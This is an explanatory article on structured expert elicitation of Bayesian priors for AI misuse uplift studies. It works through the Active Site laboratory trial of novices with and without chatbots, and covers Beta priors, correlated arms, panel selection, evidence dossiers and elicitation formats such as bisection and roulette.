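# Structured elicitation of expert priors on AI misuse uplift

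## What an expert prior on AI uplift is, and why small trials need one

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for turning what specialists know about an uncertain quantity into a probability distribution, which shows how likely each possible value is. Statisticians use such distributions as a starting point for analysing data, and public bodies use them when they must decide before good data exist. In work on AI misuse, the quantity is usually uplift, the difference that access to AI makes to people's success at a task compared with what they could do using only their other resources. Governments and AI developers fear that a chatbot could enable someone with no training to carry out dangerous biological or cyber tasks.

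A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift, however alarming its output looks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only what a model adds beyond public tools. Researchers report uplift as either the ratio of two success rates or the difference between them. Rises from 2% to 6% and from 50% to 54% are both differences of four percentage points, but their ratios are 3 and 1.08.

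Researchers usually measure uplift with a two-arm randomised trial. They randomly assign each participant to a control arm, which usually has only the internet, or an AI arm, which has the internet and AI. Everyone attempts the same task. Because assignment is random, the arms should differ on average only in their access to AI, so a gap in success too large to be luck is evidence of uplift.

Most of these trials have been small. Gupta and colleagues count 15 teams in total in a RAND Corporation study of biological attack planning. Their own study was much larger, but its participants wrote plans for experts to grade and did no laboratory work. Laboratory work is slower and more expensive to test, and it has the worst shortage of data.

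### The Active Site trial

The largest trial of hands-on laboratory work ran from June to August 2025 at Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind a chatbot). In the trial, 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks over up to 39 four-hour sessions. Together the tasks model reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but use harmless materials instead of a pathogen.

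The 76 people in the control arm could use the open internet but no AI tools. The 77 in the AI arm had the same access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Nobody received a protocol, and the only teaching was safety training and a four-hour course in using LLMs. Participants got an objective for each task, a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory that mixed the right reagents with irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm they came from.

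Before the trial began, the team set completion of all three core tasks as its main measure. The tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive over several generations), molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA into small rings called plasmids) and virus production (making a harmless virus inside cells). Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it. The table combines the team's ratios with the success rates in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary of the trial.

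| Task | AI arm | Control arm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 |
| RNA quantification (extension) | 10% | 7% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |

On the main measure, people with AI did slightly worse, but the 95% confidence interval around the ratio of 0.79 runs from 0.24 to 2.62. (Intervals calculated this way would contain the true value in 95% of repeated trials.) At one end of that range AI cuts a novice's chances by about three quarters, and at the other it multiplies them by more than two and a half, a difference that would matter to a biosecurity official.

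The trial had too few successes to give a stable result. Completing the sequence meant passing three tasks, so the chances of passing each one multiplied to a very low rate, and only nine of 153 people managed it. Two more in the AI arm would have moved the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18, from apparent harm to apparent help. In Active Site's words, "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". Hong and colleagues had chosen the trial's size expecting much higher completion rates, and experts and forecasters in a companion survey had also overestimated them. The team calculates that, at the control arm's completion rate, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of reaching statistical significance if AI doubled the odds of completion, and about 73% if AI tripled them. The trial was therefore likely to find no significant difference even if AI helped a good deal.

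A bigger trial would be the obvious solution, but this one already cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation whose staff include a co-author of the trial. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and models have improved since. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice. For the cloning task, for example, they recommended the wrong DNA fragments, whereas a 2026 model recommended the right ones. Anyone estimating uplift today therefore has to combine a handful of successes from 2025 with other knowledge, and Bayesian statistics is a way to do that openly.

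### Prior, posterior and the Beta distribution

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, the probability distribution for a quantity before taking the trial's data into account. The analyst multiplies the prior probability of each possible value by the probability of the observed data if that value were true. Rescaling these products to sum to one gives the posterior, the updated distribution. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains the quantity with 95% probability, given the prior and the data. Only an analysis with a prior can provide such a range, although most people interpret confidence intervals this way.

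For a success rate the calculation is short. Call the rate *p*, a number between 0 and 1. The standard prior for it is the Beta distribution, which has two settings, *a* and *b*, and a height at each value of *p* proportional to

p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1).

If *s* people succeed and *f* people fail, the probability of that outcome is proportional to p^s × (1−p)^f. Multiplying this expression by the prior density adds the exponents, so the posterior is another Beta distribution, with settings *a* + *s* and *b* + *f*. The prior behaves like *a* successes and *b* failures that the analyst has already seen. Its mean is a/(a+b). The sum *a* + *b*, called the prior weight, is the number of trial participants whose data would carry as much information as the prior.

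A hypothetical expert thinks that about 10% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI, and her estimate gets as much weight as data from 20 participants. Her prior is Beta(2, 18). The control arm had 5 successes and 71 failures, so the posterior is Beta(7, 89), with a mean of 7/96, or 7.3%. This mean is an average of her 10% and the observed 6.6%, with weights of 20 and 76.

To get from success rates to uplift, the analyst repeats the update for the AI arm. A computer then draws a random rate from each arm's posterior and divides the AI arm's rate by the other arm's, many thousands of times. The distribution of those ratios is the posterior for uplift.

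### Flat, weakly informative and elicited priors

The simplest choice is a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), under which every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. It has the weight of only two participants. With this prior, the posterior mean on the trial's main measure is 7.7% for the control arm (95% credible interval 2.9% to 14.5%) and 6.3% for the AI arm (2.1% to 12.6%). The two intervals almost coincide, so the question of uplift remains as open as before.

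Flat priors are not neutral, and I doubt that any virologist holds the views they imply. A flat prior on the control arm's success rate gives even odds that most untrained people would complete the whole sequence unaided. Independent flat priors on the two arms imply a 25% chance that AI at least doubles the success rate and a 25% chance that it at least halves it.

A weakly informative prior makes absurd values improbable and otherwise leaves the answer to the data. Hong and colleagues chose such priors "to softly constrain parameters to a reasonable range" in a Bayesian model that they fitted after seeing how few people had finished. The model covers all five tasks and includes a skill level for each participant and a difficulty and AI effect for each task. The team assumed that the five effects resemble one another, so results on one task inform the estimates for the rest. Cell culture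 alone had 95 successes, compared with nine for the core sequence, and the AI arm was ahead on cell culture.

This borrowing reverses the result. For completion of the core sequence, the statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that AI helped at all. For a "typical" reverse-genetics task outside the trial, the ratio is 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The paper's summary gives only the second estimate, which is a prediction about a new task and easy to mistake for the trial's main result. The upper end of its interval matches that of the raw confidence interval by coincidence. The team reads the interval as likely ruling out an uplift above 2.6. That is fair if AI helps with cloning in roughly the way it helps with cell culture, but the participants' transcripts give some reason for doubt, because the AI models explained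 cell culture well and often got cloning wrong. The team compared four versions of the statistical model and found the pooled estimate broadly stable, but the versions differed in structure, not in their priors.

An elicited prior comes from people who know the field. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, treats forming priors as one of the main uses of elicitation, alongside feeding expert judgement directly into decisions. Elicited priors are useful for studying uplift because much of the relevant evidence lies outside any one trial, in forms that are hard to capture in a formula. For example, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) sets the Active Site result beside a study of computer-based biology tasks in which novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet only. A virologist who has trained students can give a reasoned estimate,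 with a range, of how much of that gain would carry over to laboratory work with cells. An elicited prior can include that estimate, whereas a weakly informative prior does not.

The same feature makes an elicited prior dangerous. Suppose an expert expects 10% of novices to succeed without AI and 30% with it, a threefold uplift. The next table shows how the trial's main result changes with the weight given to that opinion in each arm.

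| Prior weight in each arm | Control arm, posterior mean | AI arm, posterior mean | Ratio of the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (flat prior, no expert) | 7.7% | 6.3% | 0.82 |
| 4 | 6.8% | 6.4% | 0.95 |
| 20 | 7.3% | 10.3% | 1.41 |
| 100 | 8.5% | 19.2% | 2.25 |

The 20 imagined participants are few compared with the 77 real ones, but at a 30% success rate they add six imagined successes, more than the four real ones in the AI arm. When successes are this rare, a prior that would hardly matter in an ordinary trial can decide whether AI seems to help or to hinder. The third row improves on the raw data if the expert was right about novices and AI, but distorts the result if she was repeating a common belief based on benchmark scores, and the calculation can't show which is the case.

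Overconfidence makes this worse. O'Hagan cites studies in which people gave ranges they were 95% sure contained the truth, but perhaps as few as 65% of those ranges did. If an expert's range is too narrow, the resulting Beta prior has too much weight.

Where earlier trials exist, their results can supply a prior without asking experts. Weber (2025), in *Getting started with RBesT (binary)*, describes clinical-trial software that builds a prior for a new trial's control group from the results of past trials and widens it to allow for differences between them. Until 2026 uplift researchers had almost no data to put into such a tool. They now have one sizeable control arm, and METR counts that baseline among the trial's main benefits, since novices' unaided ability had been a major point of disagreement. A repeat of the trial could therefore take much of its control-arm prior from data, with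 some allowance for different recruits and tasks. Expert judgement has most to contribute on the effect of a newer model, for which no such data exist.

### Protocols, and the objection to using opinion at all

Casual questioning produces poor priors, so organisers follow a protocol, usually from one of three main families. In the Sheffield method, a small group of experts make private estimates, then discuss their differences under a trained facilitator and agree on one distribution. In Cooke's classical model, the organisers test each expert on seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know, and give more weight to those who do well, with no discussion among the experts. Delphi methods, including the IDEA protocol, use rounds of separate estimates, with feedback or discussion between rounds and a formula to combine the final answers. Nobody has established which family gives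 the most accurate priors. O'Hagan points out that a proper test would need many genuine experts, randomly assigned to different protocols, and questions whose answers eventually become known.

Critics' main objection to any expert prior is that it lets opinion stand in for evidence, and more so the smaller the trial. This worry has some force for AI misuse because many of the people best placed to judge uplift also work on AI risk or advise on policy. A panel that already believed in large uplift could give the analyst a prior that nine successes would never overturn. The published figure would then look like a trial result but mostly restate what the panel already believed.

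O'Hagan does not dispute that elicited priors are subjective, but he argues that judgement enters every stage of scientific work and should be exercised carefully and recorded. The Active Site trial supports his first point. After the sessions had ended, but before anyone on the analysis team knew which participants had used AI, the team cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level because participants had received too little DNA to reach it. The decision to pool five tasks was also a judgement, and it changed the estimate for the core sequence from 0.79 to 1.32.

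Those choices are tolerable because readers can see them and ask what other choices would have produced. Organisers should make an elicited prior just as open to scrutiny by fixing it before the results are known, publishing the experts' reasons with it, and printing the posterior next to the one that a flat or weakly informative prior would give. A reader who saw only the ratio of 1.41 in the table above would think the trial had found uplift, but the flat-prior ratio of 0.82 shows that the uplift came from the expert's prior.

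## Choosing the quantity, the panel and the briefing

The imagined expert behind the ratio of 1.41 gave a success rate for each arm, and the analyst calculated the uplift from them. Organisers should ask for success rates rather than an odds ratio, because experts can estimate rates from what they have observed. A virologist who has trained beginners has seen some keep cells alive and others lose them to contamination, so she can picture a hundred novices and estimate how many would finish.

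### Asking for rates

Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, reviewed 16 sets of elicitation guidelines to develop a standard procedure for health-care decisions. They recommend asking for quantities an expert could observe, such as proportions, and avoiding odds ratios, variances and regression coefficients. Panelists are chosen for their knowledge of the subject, and few have much training in statistics. Bojke and colleagues say there is little empirical evidence for the rule, but arithmetic supports it. The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. Doubling the odds in the Active Site control arm would have raised completion of the core tasks from 6.6% to 12.3%, which is almost double, but success at cell culture only from 55% to 71%. An expert who answered "AI doubles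 the odds" for both tasks probably wouldn't intend such different increases.

Plain ratios and differences cause trouble too. Here are two invented experts:

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | 8 points |
| Expert B | 30% | 40% | 1.33 | 10 points |

A appears to expect more uplift than B if the organisers ask by what factor AI improves a novice's chances, but less if they ask how many more people in every 100 would succeed. The average also depends on the scale. The mean of the two ratios is 1.67, but the mean rates are 19% and 28%, which give a ratio of 1.47.

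Policy uses both scales. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic set a twofold rise in scores on written protocols as a threshold in its own trials. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) defines a threshold as a rise of ten percentage points in the share of science graduates who can make a virus. An analyst who has both rates can calculate whichever measure a decision needs.

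The question "How many of 100 novices would finish?" can also cause confusion. Suppose an expert is certain that the true rate is 10%. The number of successes among any particular 100 people would still vary by luck, so her 90% range for that number should be about 5 to 15. An analyst who read that range as doubt about the rate would give her a prior weight of about 100, even though she has no doubt about the rate. Bojke and colleagues warn that experts easily confuse variation between cases with uncertainty about the average. Asking about the average over a very large group avoids this problem, for example with "Out of every 100 such people, how many would finish on average?"

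### Linking the two arms

An expert's beliefs about the two rates are linked, because both arms will do better if the recruits are more able, or the tasks easier, than she assumed. Separate priors for the two arms leave out this link and so can badly distort the prior for uplift.

Suppose her middle estimates are 10% without AI and 20% with it, and her 90% ranges are 4.4% to 23% and 8.8% to 46%. If the analyst treats the two rates as lognormal and independent, the 90% interval for their ratio is 0.6 to 6.4, and the chance that AI makes novices worse is 16%. If the analyst instead assumes a correlation of 0.8 between the logarithms of the rates, the same two ranges give an interval of 1.2 to 3.4, and the chance that AI makes novices worse falls to about 1%.

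Few experts could state a correlation, but most can answer a question that begins "suppose". The Sheffield group's extension method relies on such questions. Holzhauer, Hampson and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting judgements about dependent quantities of interest*, set out its steps, which translate to an uplift trial as follows:

1. Obtain a distribution for the control arm's rate, either from the experts or from data. With a flat prior, Active Site's control arm gives a median of about 7% and a 90% interval of about 3.5% to 13%, which the analyst should widen if the new recruits or tasks differ.
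2. Fix the control rate at its median and ask for a full distribution for the AI arm. "Suppose 7 in every 100 finish with only the internet. How many would finish if they also had these models?"
3. Change the supposed control rate and ask only for a new median each time, first at the two ends of the range and then at points in between.
4. Fit a curve through the medians, and agree with the experts on how the spread around it should change. In the simulation, the computer then takes each AI rate from the distribution that goes with the control rate it has just drawn.

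An expert's answers to the second and third steps might look like this:

| Supposed control rate | Median for the AI arm | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7% | 2.3 | 4 points |
| 5% | 11% | 2.2 | 6 points |
| 7% | 14% | 2.0 | 7 points |
| 9% | 17% | 1.9 | 8 points |
| 13% | 22% | 1.7 | 9 points |

This expert thinks that when more people would succeed without AI, AI multiplies the number of successes by a smaller factor but adds more of them. Asking only about the ratio or only about the difference would not have shown this.

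Holzhauer and colleagues used the method at the drug company Novartis to predict how far an asthma drug would reduce attacks. An earlier trial had measured the drug's effect on eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, but none had measured its effect on attacks. Five experts first assumed a 65% cut in eosinophils in patients' sputum and agreed on a distribution for the fall in attacks, with a median of 33% and a 90% interval of 12% to 56%. They then gave medians for cuts of 50%, 75%, 60% and 70%, and the organisers chose that order so that the experts would think afresh about each one. The results of the final trials matched the panel's judgements well, but this is only one case.

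The extension method suits quantities with a natural order, and the arms of an uplift trial have one, since AI adds to what people could already do. Where there is no natural order, the Sheffield group's shortcut is to ask experts for the probability that the two quantities will both fall above their medians or both fall below them. An answer of 80% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.8. Templates and software for the extension method have been free to download since 2019, according to *Welcome to SHELF v4* (O'Hagan, 2019; SHELF is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework).

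### What the question must fix

Holzhauer and colleagues insist that each quantity must have a single true value, even though nobody knows it yet. "The success rate of novices with AI" fails that test. A question for a repeat of the Active Site trial might read:

> Think of a very large group of adults in a university city, each with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in a biology laboratory. They work alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They can read anything on the internet but cannot ask another person for help. They can also use any chatbot that Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI has released by 1 January 2027, with safety classifiers off. Out of every 100 people who start, how many on average will complete all three core tasks to the standard on the attached sheet? Count people who drop out as failures.

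Each detail could change an expert's answer. Half of the Active Site participants studied a biological science, so an expert who pictures members of the general public will guess too low. The main analysis included 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions. Excluding them raises the cell culture success rate from 55% to 62.5% in the control arm and from 69% to 80% in the AI arm.

The list of models needs a date because developers release new ones during trials. Participants in the Active Site trial got access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The question must also specify whether safeguards are on. A trial measures what the models can do for a novice if classifiers are off, and what a novice can get from the public product if they are on. An expert who assumes that the chatbot will refuse half the questions is not estimating the first of these quantities.

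The success criterion can change the success rate several-fold. To pass the cloning task, participants had to make both plasmids with no errors in the DNA sequence, apart from a few permitted variants. For the intermediate milestone, they needed only one plasmid, with up to ten mutations allowed in its important regions. Organisers should give experts the exact standard and the rule for changing it if the trial has problems.

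The setting may matter most. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on computer-based problems for up to 13 hours. Those with AI did substantially better than those without, and on several benchmarks they beat experts. The Active Site participants had up to 156 hours in a real laboratory, and the trial found no clear gain from AI. An expert asked only whether AI helps novices with biology could defend either yes or no, depending on which setting they had in mind.

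### From the trial to an attack

A prior for a trial should describe the trial's likely results. Experts on AI misuse care more about what attackers could do, and they may estimate that instead unless the question explicitly asks about the trial.

Hong and colleagues list several differences between their participants' situation and an attacker's. Participants had an easier task in some ways, because they did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, they worked on separate tasks instead of one combined project, and the team had simplified some of the work, cloning in particular. But they also could not study at home or ask a knowledgeable friend, which made success harder. The team warns against treating the result as a worst case for newer models or for chatbots with specialised tools.

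The probability of a catastrophe is further away still. Righetti, also a co-author of the Active Site trial, estimates it for attacks by individuals or very small groups, using a chain of six quantities: the number of people of a given type, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share the authorities would catch or stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the deaths if it does. In his main scenario, AI enables an extra ten in every 100 science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps with planning. The yearly probability of such an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0% (90% interval: 0.15% to 13%).

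A laboratory trial bears directly on only one of those six quantities, the share who could make a virus. In Righetti's scenario that share rises elevenfold among science graduates, from 1% to 11%, while the probability of an epidemic rises about sevenfold, so the risk doesn't rise in proportion to the uplift in a trial. The quantities also call for different expertise. A virologist knows how often beginners fail at cell culture but has no special knowledge of how many people would attempt an attack. If a panel is asked to estimate "the risk from AI" as a single number, two virologists who agree about the laboratory could give very different answers because they disagree about terrorists. Organisers who need an estimate of the overall risk should put the other questions to people who study them.

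### Splitting the task into steps

The guidelines that Bojke and colleagues reviewed agree that organisers should break a complicated quantity into simpler ones. A cell biologist may know roughly how many novices can keep cells alive but have little idea how many can finish a whole sequence of lab tasks. Studies of AI-assisted cyberattacks similarly break an attack into stages, and tie each estimate to a model's benchmark score.

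Anterola and colleagues point out that multiplying the success rates for each step gives the exact overall rate if each rate refers only to people who have passed the earlier steps. If the rates refer to everyone, the result is wrong unless success at one step is independent of success at the next. In a laboratory, success at different steps is strongly correlated, because careful people tend to do well at every step and people who stop attending fail all the remaining ones.

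The Active Site results show how large the error from treating steps as independent can be. In the control arm, 55% of participants succeeded at cell culture, 18% at cloning and 12% at virus production. Multiplying these rates gives 1.2%, or about one of the arm's 76 participants, but five completed all three tasks. Part of the gap arises because participants had to succeed at cell culture before starting virus production, so the 12% already accounts for that step. Leaving out the cell-culture rate raises the product to 2.2%, still only a third of the observed 6.6%, because the same people tended to succeed at both cloning and virus production. Assuming independence also distorts uplift. The three-step product for the AI arm is 2.0%, which implies a ratio of about 1.6. The observed ratio was 0.79, though this figure is also uncertain because it is based on only nine successes.

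Hong and colleagues allowed for some of this when they planned the trial. They expected 53% of the control arm to succeed at cell culture, 58.5% at cloning and 42% at virus production, which multiply to 13.0%. They also assumed a correlation of 0.40 between cell culture and virus production, which raised the chance of passing both from 22% to 32% and the chance of completing all three tasks to 18.8%. In the AI arm, the same assumption raised the chance of completing all three from 31.2% to 40.4%. These totals were far too high, but the estimates for each step show where the planners went wrong. They were almost exactly right about cell culture, but their estimate for cloning was three times the observed rate.

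It is also a mistake to assume that the expert's errors are independent across steps. An expert who overrates novices at one step has probably overrated them at the others. For example, an expert might give each of three steps a middle estimate of 30% and a 90% range of 16% to 58%, with each rate applying to people who passed the previous step. The 90% range for the whole sequence is 0.9% to 8.4% if the expert's errors are independent, but 0.4% to 19% if they all go the same way. Analysts who draw each step's rate independently in a simulation get the narrower range, so their prior carries too much weight.

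Some steps can also be done in more than one way. An intruder can get into a network through a phishing email or a software flaw, and needs only one to work. If each route succeeds 20% of the time, Anterola and colleagues' formula gives a 36% chance that at least one succeeds, or 1 − (0.8 × 0.8). An analyst who counted only one route would underestimate the risk. But the formula assumes that the routes fail independently, and if the same defences tend to stop both, the true figure is between 20% and 36%.

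More steps mean more possible correlations to judge. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note that five quantities have ten pairs that could be correlated, and ten quantities have 45. They write that most current risk models assume independence and that this assumption is "rarely justified". Some workshop participants doubted that finer detail was worth having when the data are so thin, because it can make a guess look precise.

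For a trial like Active Site's, three or four steps are probably enough. Organisers can ask each expert to estimate the success rate at each step among people who completed the previous one ("of every 100 people who have kept their cells alive, how many will go on to produce the virus?"), then ask directly for the success rate over the whole sequence. If multiplying the step estimates gives a different figure from the direct estimate, the expert should find out why before the analyst uses either.

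### Who should be on the panel

Published guidelines agree on five to ten experts, and Bojke and colleagues set a minimum of five in their own standard. These numbers are mostly convention, because their review found hardly any experiments to support organisers' choices. But with three people, one unusual opinion has a lot of influence, and with more than ten, a discussion becomes hard to run.

The mix of experts on a panel deserves at least as much thought as the number. The asthma panel had five members, all from Novartis. Two of them, a clinician and a statistician, worked on the drug. The other three were a second clinician, a specialist in turning laboratory findings into treatments and an expert on drug regulation. They did not work on the drug, and were included because the organisers wanted to hear from people with no attachment to the project. For biological attacks, Anterola and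 colleagues would include biosecurity experts who can relate benchmark results to practice, specialists in biological weapons, and people who work on defences. A panel on a laboratory trial needs fewer weapons specialists and more people who have taught laboratory work to beginners. It should also include someone who has watched novices use chatbots, because many use them badly. In the Active Site trial, 40% of participants in the AI arm never uploaded an image to a model.

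Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that meaningful estimates require knowledge of both laboratory work and current AI, and that very few people have both. Organisers can partly make up for this by putting the two kinds of specialist on one panel and letting them question each other. Some also add superforecasters. Others have tried using language models in place of experts, but Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the estimates then come from the same kind of system as those under study.

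In the plain-language summary of *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making* (2021), Bojke and colleagues caution that their standard may not suit treatments that patients cannot yet get. An expert on such a treatment has to reason from something similar, as does anyone judging a model that no novice has yet used in a laboratory. Bojke and colleagues suggest that a panel may need to discuss early technologies as a group, although their standard otherwise favours separate interviews.

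Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in such a small field. The funders of the Active Site trial included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Each had a representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the design. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also helped with the study. An employee of an AI company may know the models better than anyone, but also has a financial stake in how dangerous they appear. A biosecurity researcher may depend on grants that exist because people fear AI misuse.

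Excluding every expert with a conflict of interest would leave hardly anyone to ask. Bojke and colleagues doubt that a wholly unbiased expert exists, and advise organisers to record conflicts of interest, keep them to a minimum and recruit people with opposing views. They also warn against relying on recommendations, because experts tend to name people who think as they do. Organisers would do better to list the kinds of knowledge and the range of opinions the panel needs, then search publications for people who fit. Anyone who has seen the trial's results must be left off the panel that forms its prior.

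### The evidence dossier

Before the experts give any numbers, the organisers send them a dossier, a summary of the relevant evidence and its weaknesses. Holzhauer and colleagues explain that it is meant to give everyone the same facts and keep them fresh in mind. Any remaining disagreement then comes from how people interpret the evidence. The asthma dossier covered four early trials of the drug and 22 trials of other treatments, which showed how changes in eosinophils were related to changes in attacks.

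A dossier on laboratory uplift would start with the Active Site success rates for each task and arm, with their intervals. It should also describe how participants used the models, since this affects how much a better model would help. People in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used the models more were not measurably better at cell culture. Both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The dossier should then set out what has changed since 2025, including newer models' benchmark scores and the evidence that a 2026 model chose the right DNA fragments for cloning. Experts also need the computer-based studies, with a clear statement that the tasks involved no laboratory work. Omitting either the large gains in the computer-based studies or the weak laboratory result would bias the panel.

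An expert judging a novice's chances needs to know the kind of task, the time allowed, the resources, the pass mark and past success rates. She does not need instructions for making anything dangerous or a list of the mistakes that stop people. Organisers can describe the tasks fairly fully when a trial uses harmless stand-ins, but questions about real pathogens or working cyberattacks need more care. For risk models in general, the workshop participants in Jackson and colleagues' study favoured tiered disclosure, in which general findings circulate widely and only trusted technical bodies see the sensitive details. A panel can do the same by giving everyone a general dossier and restricting an annex to members who have the clearance and a reason to read it. Members who see different evidence may disagree for that reason alone, so the organisers should record who read what.

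Experts can also reveal sensitive detail. A virologist who explains why she expects most novices to fail may name the exact obstacle and how to get round it. Guidelines recommend collecting and publishing such reasons, so someone with security experience should read them before they are published. The Active Site team had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts, which weighed the risks of publishing the trial before authorising it.

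Finally, all the guidelines call for a pilot. The organisers give the question and the dossier to a few people outside the panel and ask each to explain what they think the question means. If one assumes that participants can ask a friend for help and another assumes that the chatbot will refuse to help, the wording needs more work.

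## Getting a probability distribution from one expert

Once the pilot has settled the wording, a facilitator questions each expert alone. The facilitator might ask a virologist how many novices in every 100 would finish with AI if 7 would finish without it. The virologist may answer "14" straight away, but a prior is the whole distribution around that 14, and hardly anyone can write one down unaided. The facilitator therefore asks for a few points on the distribution, and a computer fills in the rest.

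Experiments on how people judge samples suggest which points of a distribution to ask an expert for. Dstl's *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from the UK's defence science laboratory, describes one from 1961 in which an audience saw grids of 400 red and blue squares for a few seconds each and estimated the share of red. In this and similar experiments, the average guess was usually within 5% of the truth. People also judge medians fairly well, even in skewed samples, but they judge variances and the extremes of a distribution badly. The people in these experiments could see the data, unlike a virologist thinking about next year's AI models. Dstl accepts this limitation but still advises facilitators to ask about the middle of the distribution and not about the 1st and 99th percentiles.

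### Bisection, worked through

Bisection, also known as the quartile method, builds the distribution from a series of even bets. With the virologist it might go like this:

1. **Limits.** She gives the lowest and highest rates she finds plausible, 2% and 35%. The facilitator asks her to imagine a report that the true rate is 38%. If she would suspect a mistake in the report, her limit stands. If she would believe it, she should raise the limit.
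2. **Median.** She names the rate that the truth is equally likely to fall above or below: 14%.
3. **Quartiles.** She splits the range below 14% into two parts that seem equally likely, and does the same above it. She chooses 11% and 17%. Dstl suggests asking where she would be equally happy to bet £10 on either side of the line.
4. **Check.** The four ranges (2% to 11%, 11% to 14%, 14% to 17% and 17% to 35%) should now seem equally likely to her. If they don't, she adjusts the numbers.
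5. **Fit.** The computer looks for the curve that comes closest to her answers, usually by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the points. Beta(8, 48) puts 25%, 51% and 74% of the probability below her three values, where an exact fit would put 25%, 50% and 75%.

O'Hagan explains in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* that the purpose of the limits is to make the expert think about the whole range before she settles on one value. The limits are not used to fit the distribution.

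The facilitator then shows her what her answers imply. Under Beta(8, 48), there is a 5% chance that the rate is below 7.5% and a 5% chance that it is above 22.6%. Dstl would have her explain why the truth is unlikely to be so low or so high. She can't defend the upper figure, because under this distribution the chance of a rate above 30% is about one in 400, and she has just called 35% plausible. The prior weight of 56 is also equivalent to having watched 56 novices attempt the tasks with these models, but she has watched none. She keeps her median and moves the quartiles out to 9% and 20%. Beta(3, 17), with quartiles of 9.2% and 19.6%, is a close match.

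| | First answers | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Quartiles | 11% and 17% | 9% and 20% |
| Fitted distribution | Beta(8, 48) | Beta(3, 17) |
| 5th and 95th percentiles | 7.5% and 22.6% | 4.4% and 29.6% |
| Chance of a rate above 30% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| Prior weight | 56 | 20 |

Moving the quartiles by two or three points cut the prior weight by almost two thirds. This sensitivity worries me because I doubt many people can tell whether their lower quartile is 9% or 11%. In Dstl's own trial of the method, four analysts estimated the road distance between two football stadiums, and the general view afterwards was that the quartile questions were hard to grasp at first. The method therefore needs to include feedback on the tails and the prior weight, where an expert may spot an error more easily than in the quartiles themselves.

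Dstl suggests asking for the "most likely" value instead of the median, to avoid confusing the expert. This is risky for success rates near zero, which give lopsided distributions. The two values agree when a distribution is symmetrical, but under Beta(3, 17) the most likely value is 11% and the median is 14%. An expert who gave the most likely value when asked for the median would understate the uplift she expects.

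### Tertiles, probabilities and chips

Three other formats are in common use. The virologist's revised beliefs would look like this in each:

| Format | What the facilitator asks | Her answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bisection | Which values cut the range into four equally likely parts? | 9%, 14%, 20% |
| Tertiles | Which values cut it into three equally likely parts? | 11%, 17% |
| Probability | How likely is a rate below 10%? Above 21%? | 30%, 20% |
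| Roulette | Place 20 chips in seven bins, each five points wide, from 0% to 35% | 1, 5, 5, 4, 3, 1, 1 |

In the tertile method, the expert also gives limits and a median, which serve as a check. In the probability method, the facilitator asks for the limits and median first, then sets each cut-off a third of the way from the median to the limit. In this example, the cut-offs are 10% and 21%. The expert then gives the probabilities, so she doesn't have to search for a value that makes two ranges equally likely.

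The roulette method is the easiest to explain. Each of the 20 chips stands for 5% of the probability, and the expert can see the shape of her distribution as she builds it. However, the layout of the bins affects the answer. People tend to spread probability across whatever categories they see, so they give more to two narrow bins than to one wide bin covering the same values. O'Hagan tested this on people attending one of his courses, who estimated how many medals China would win at the next Summer Olympics. Those with a single bin for "less than 60" gave it an average probability of 7.7%, while those who saw the same range split in two gave the halves 10.4% in total. He notes that the sample was small and describes the result as only supportive.

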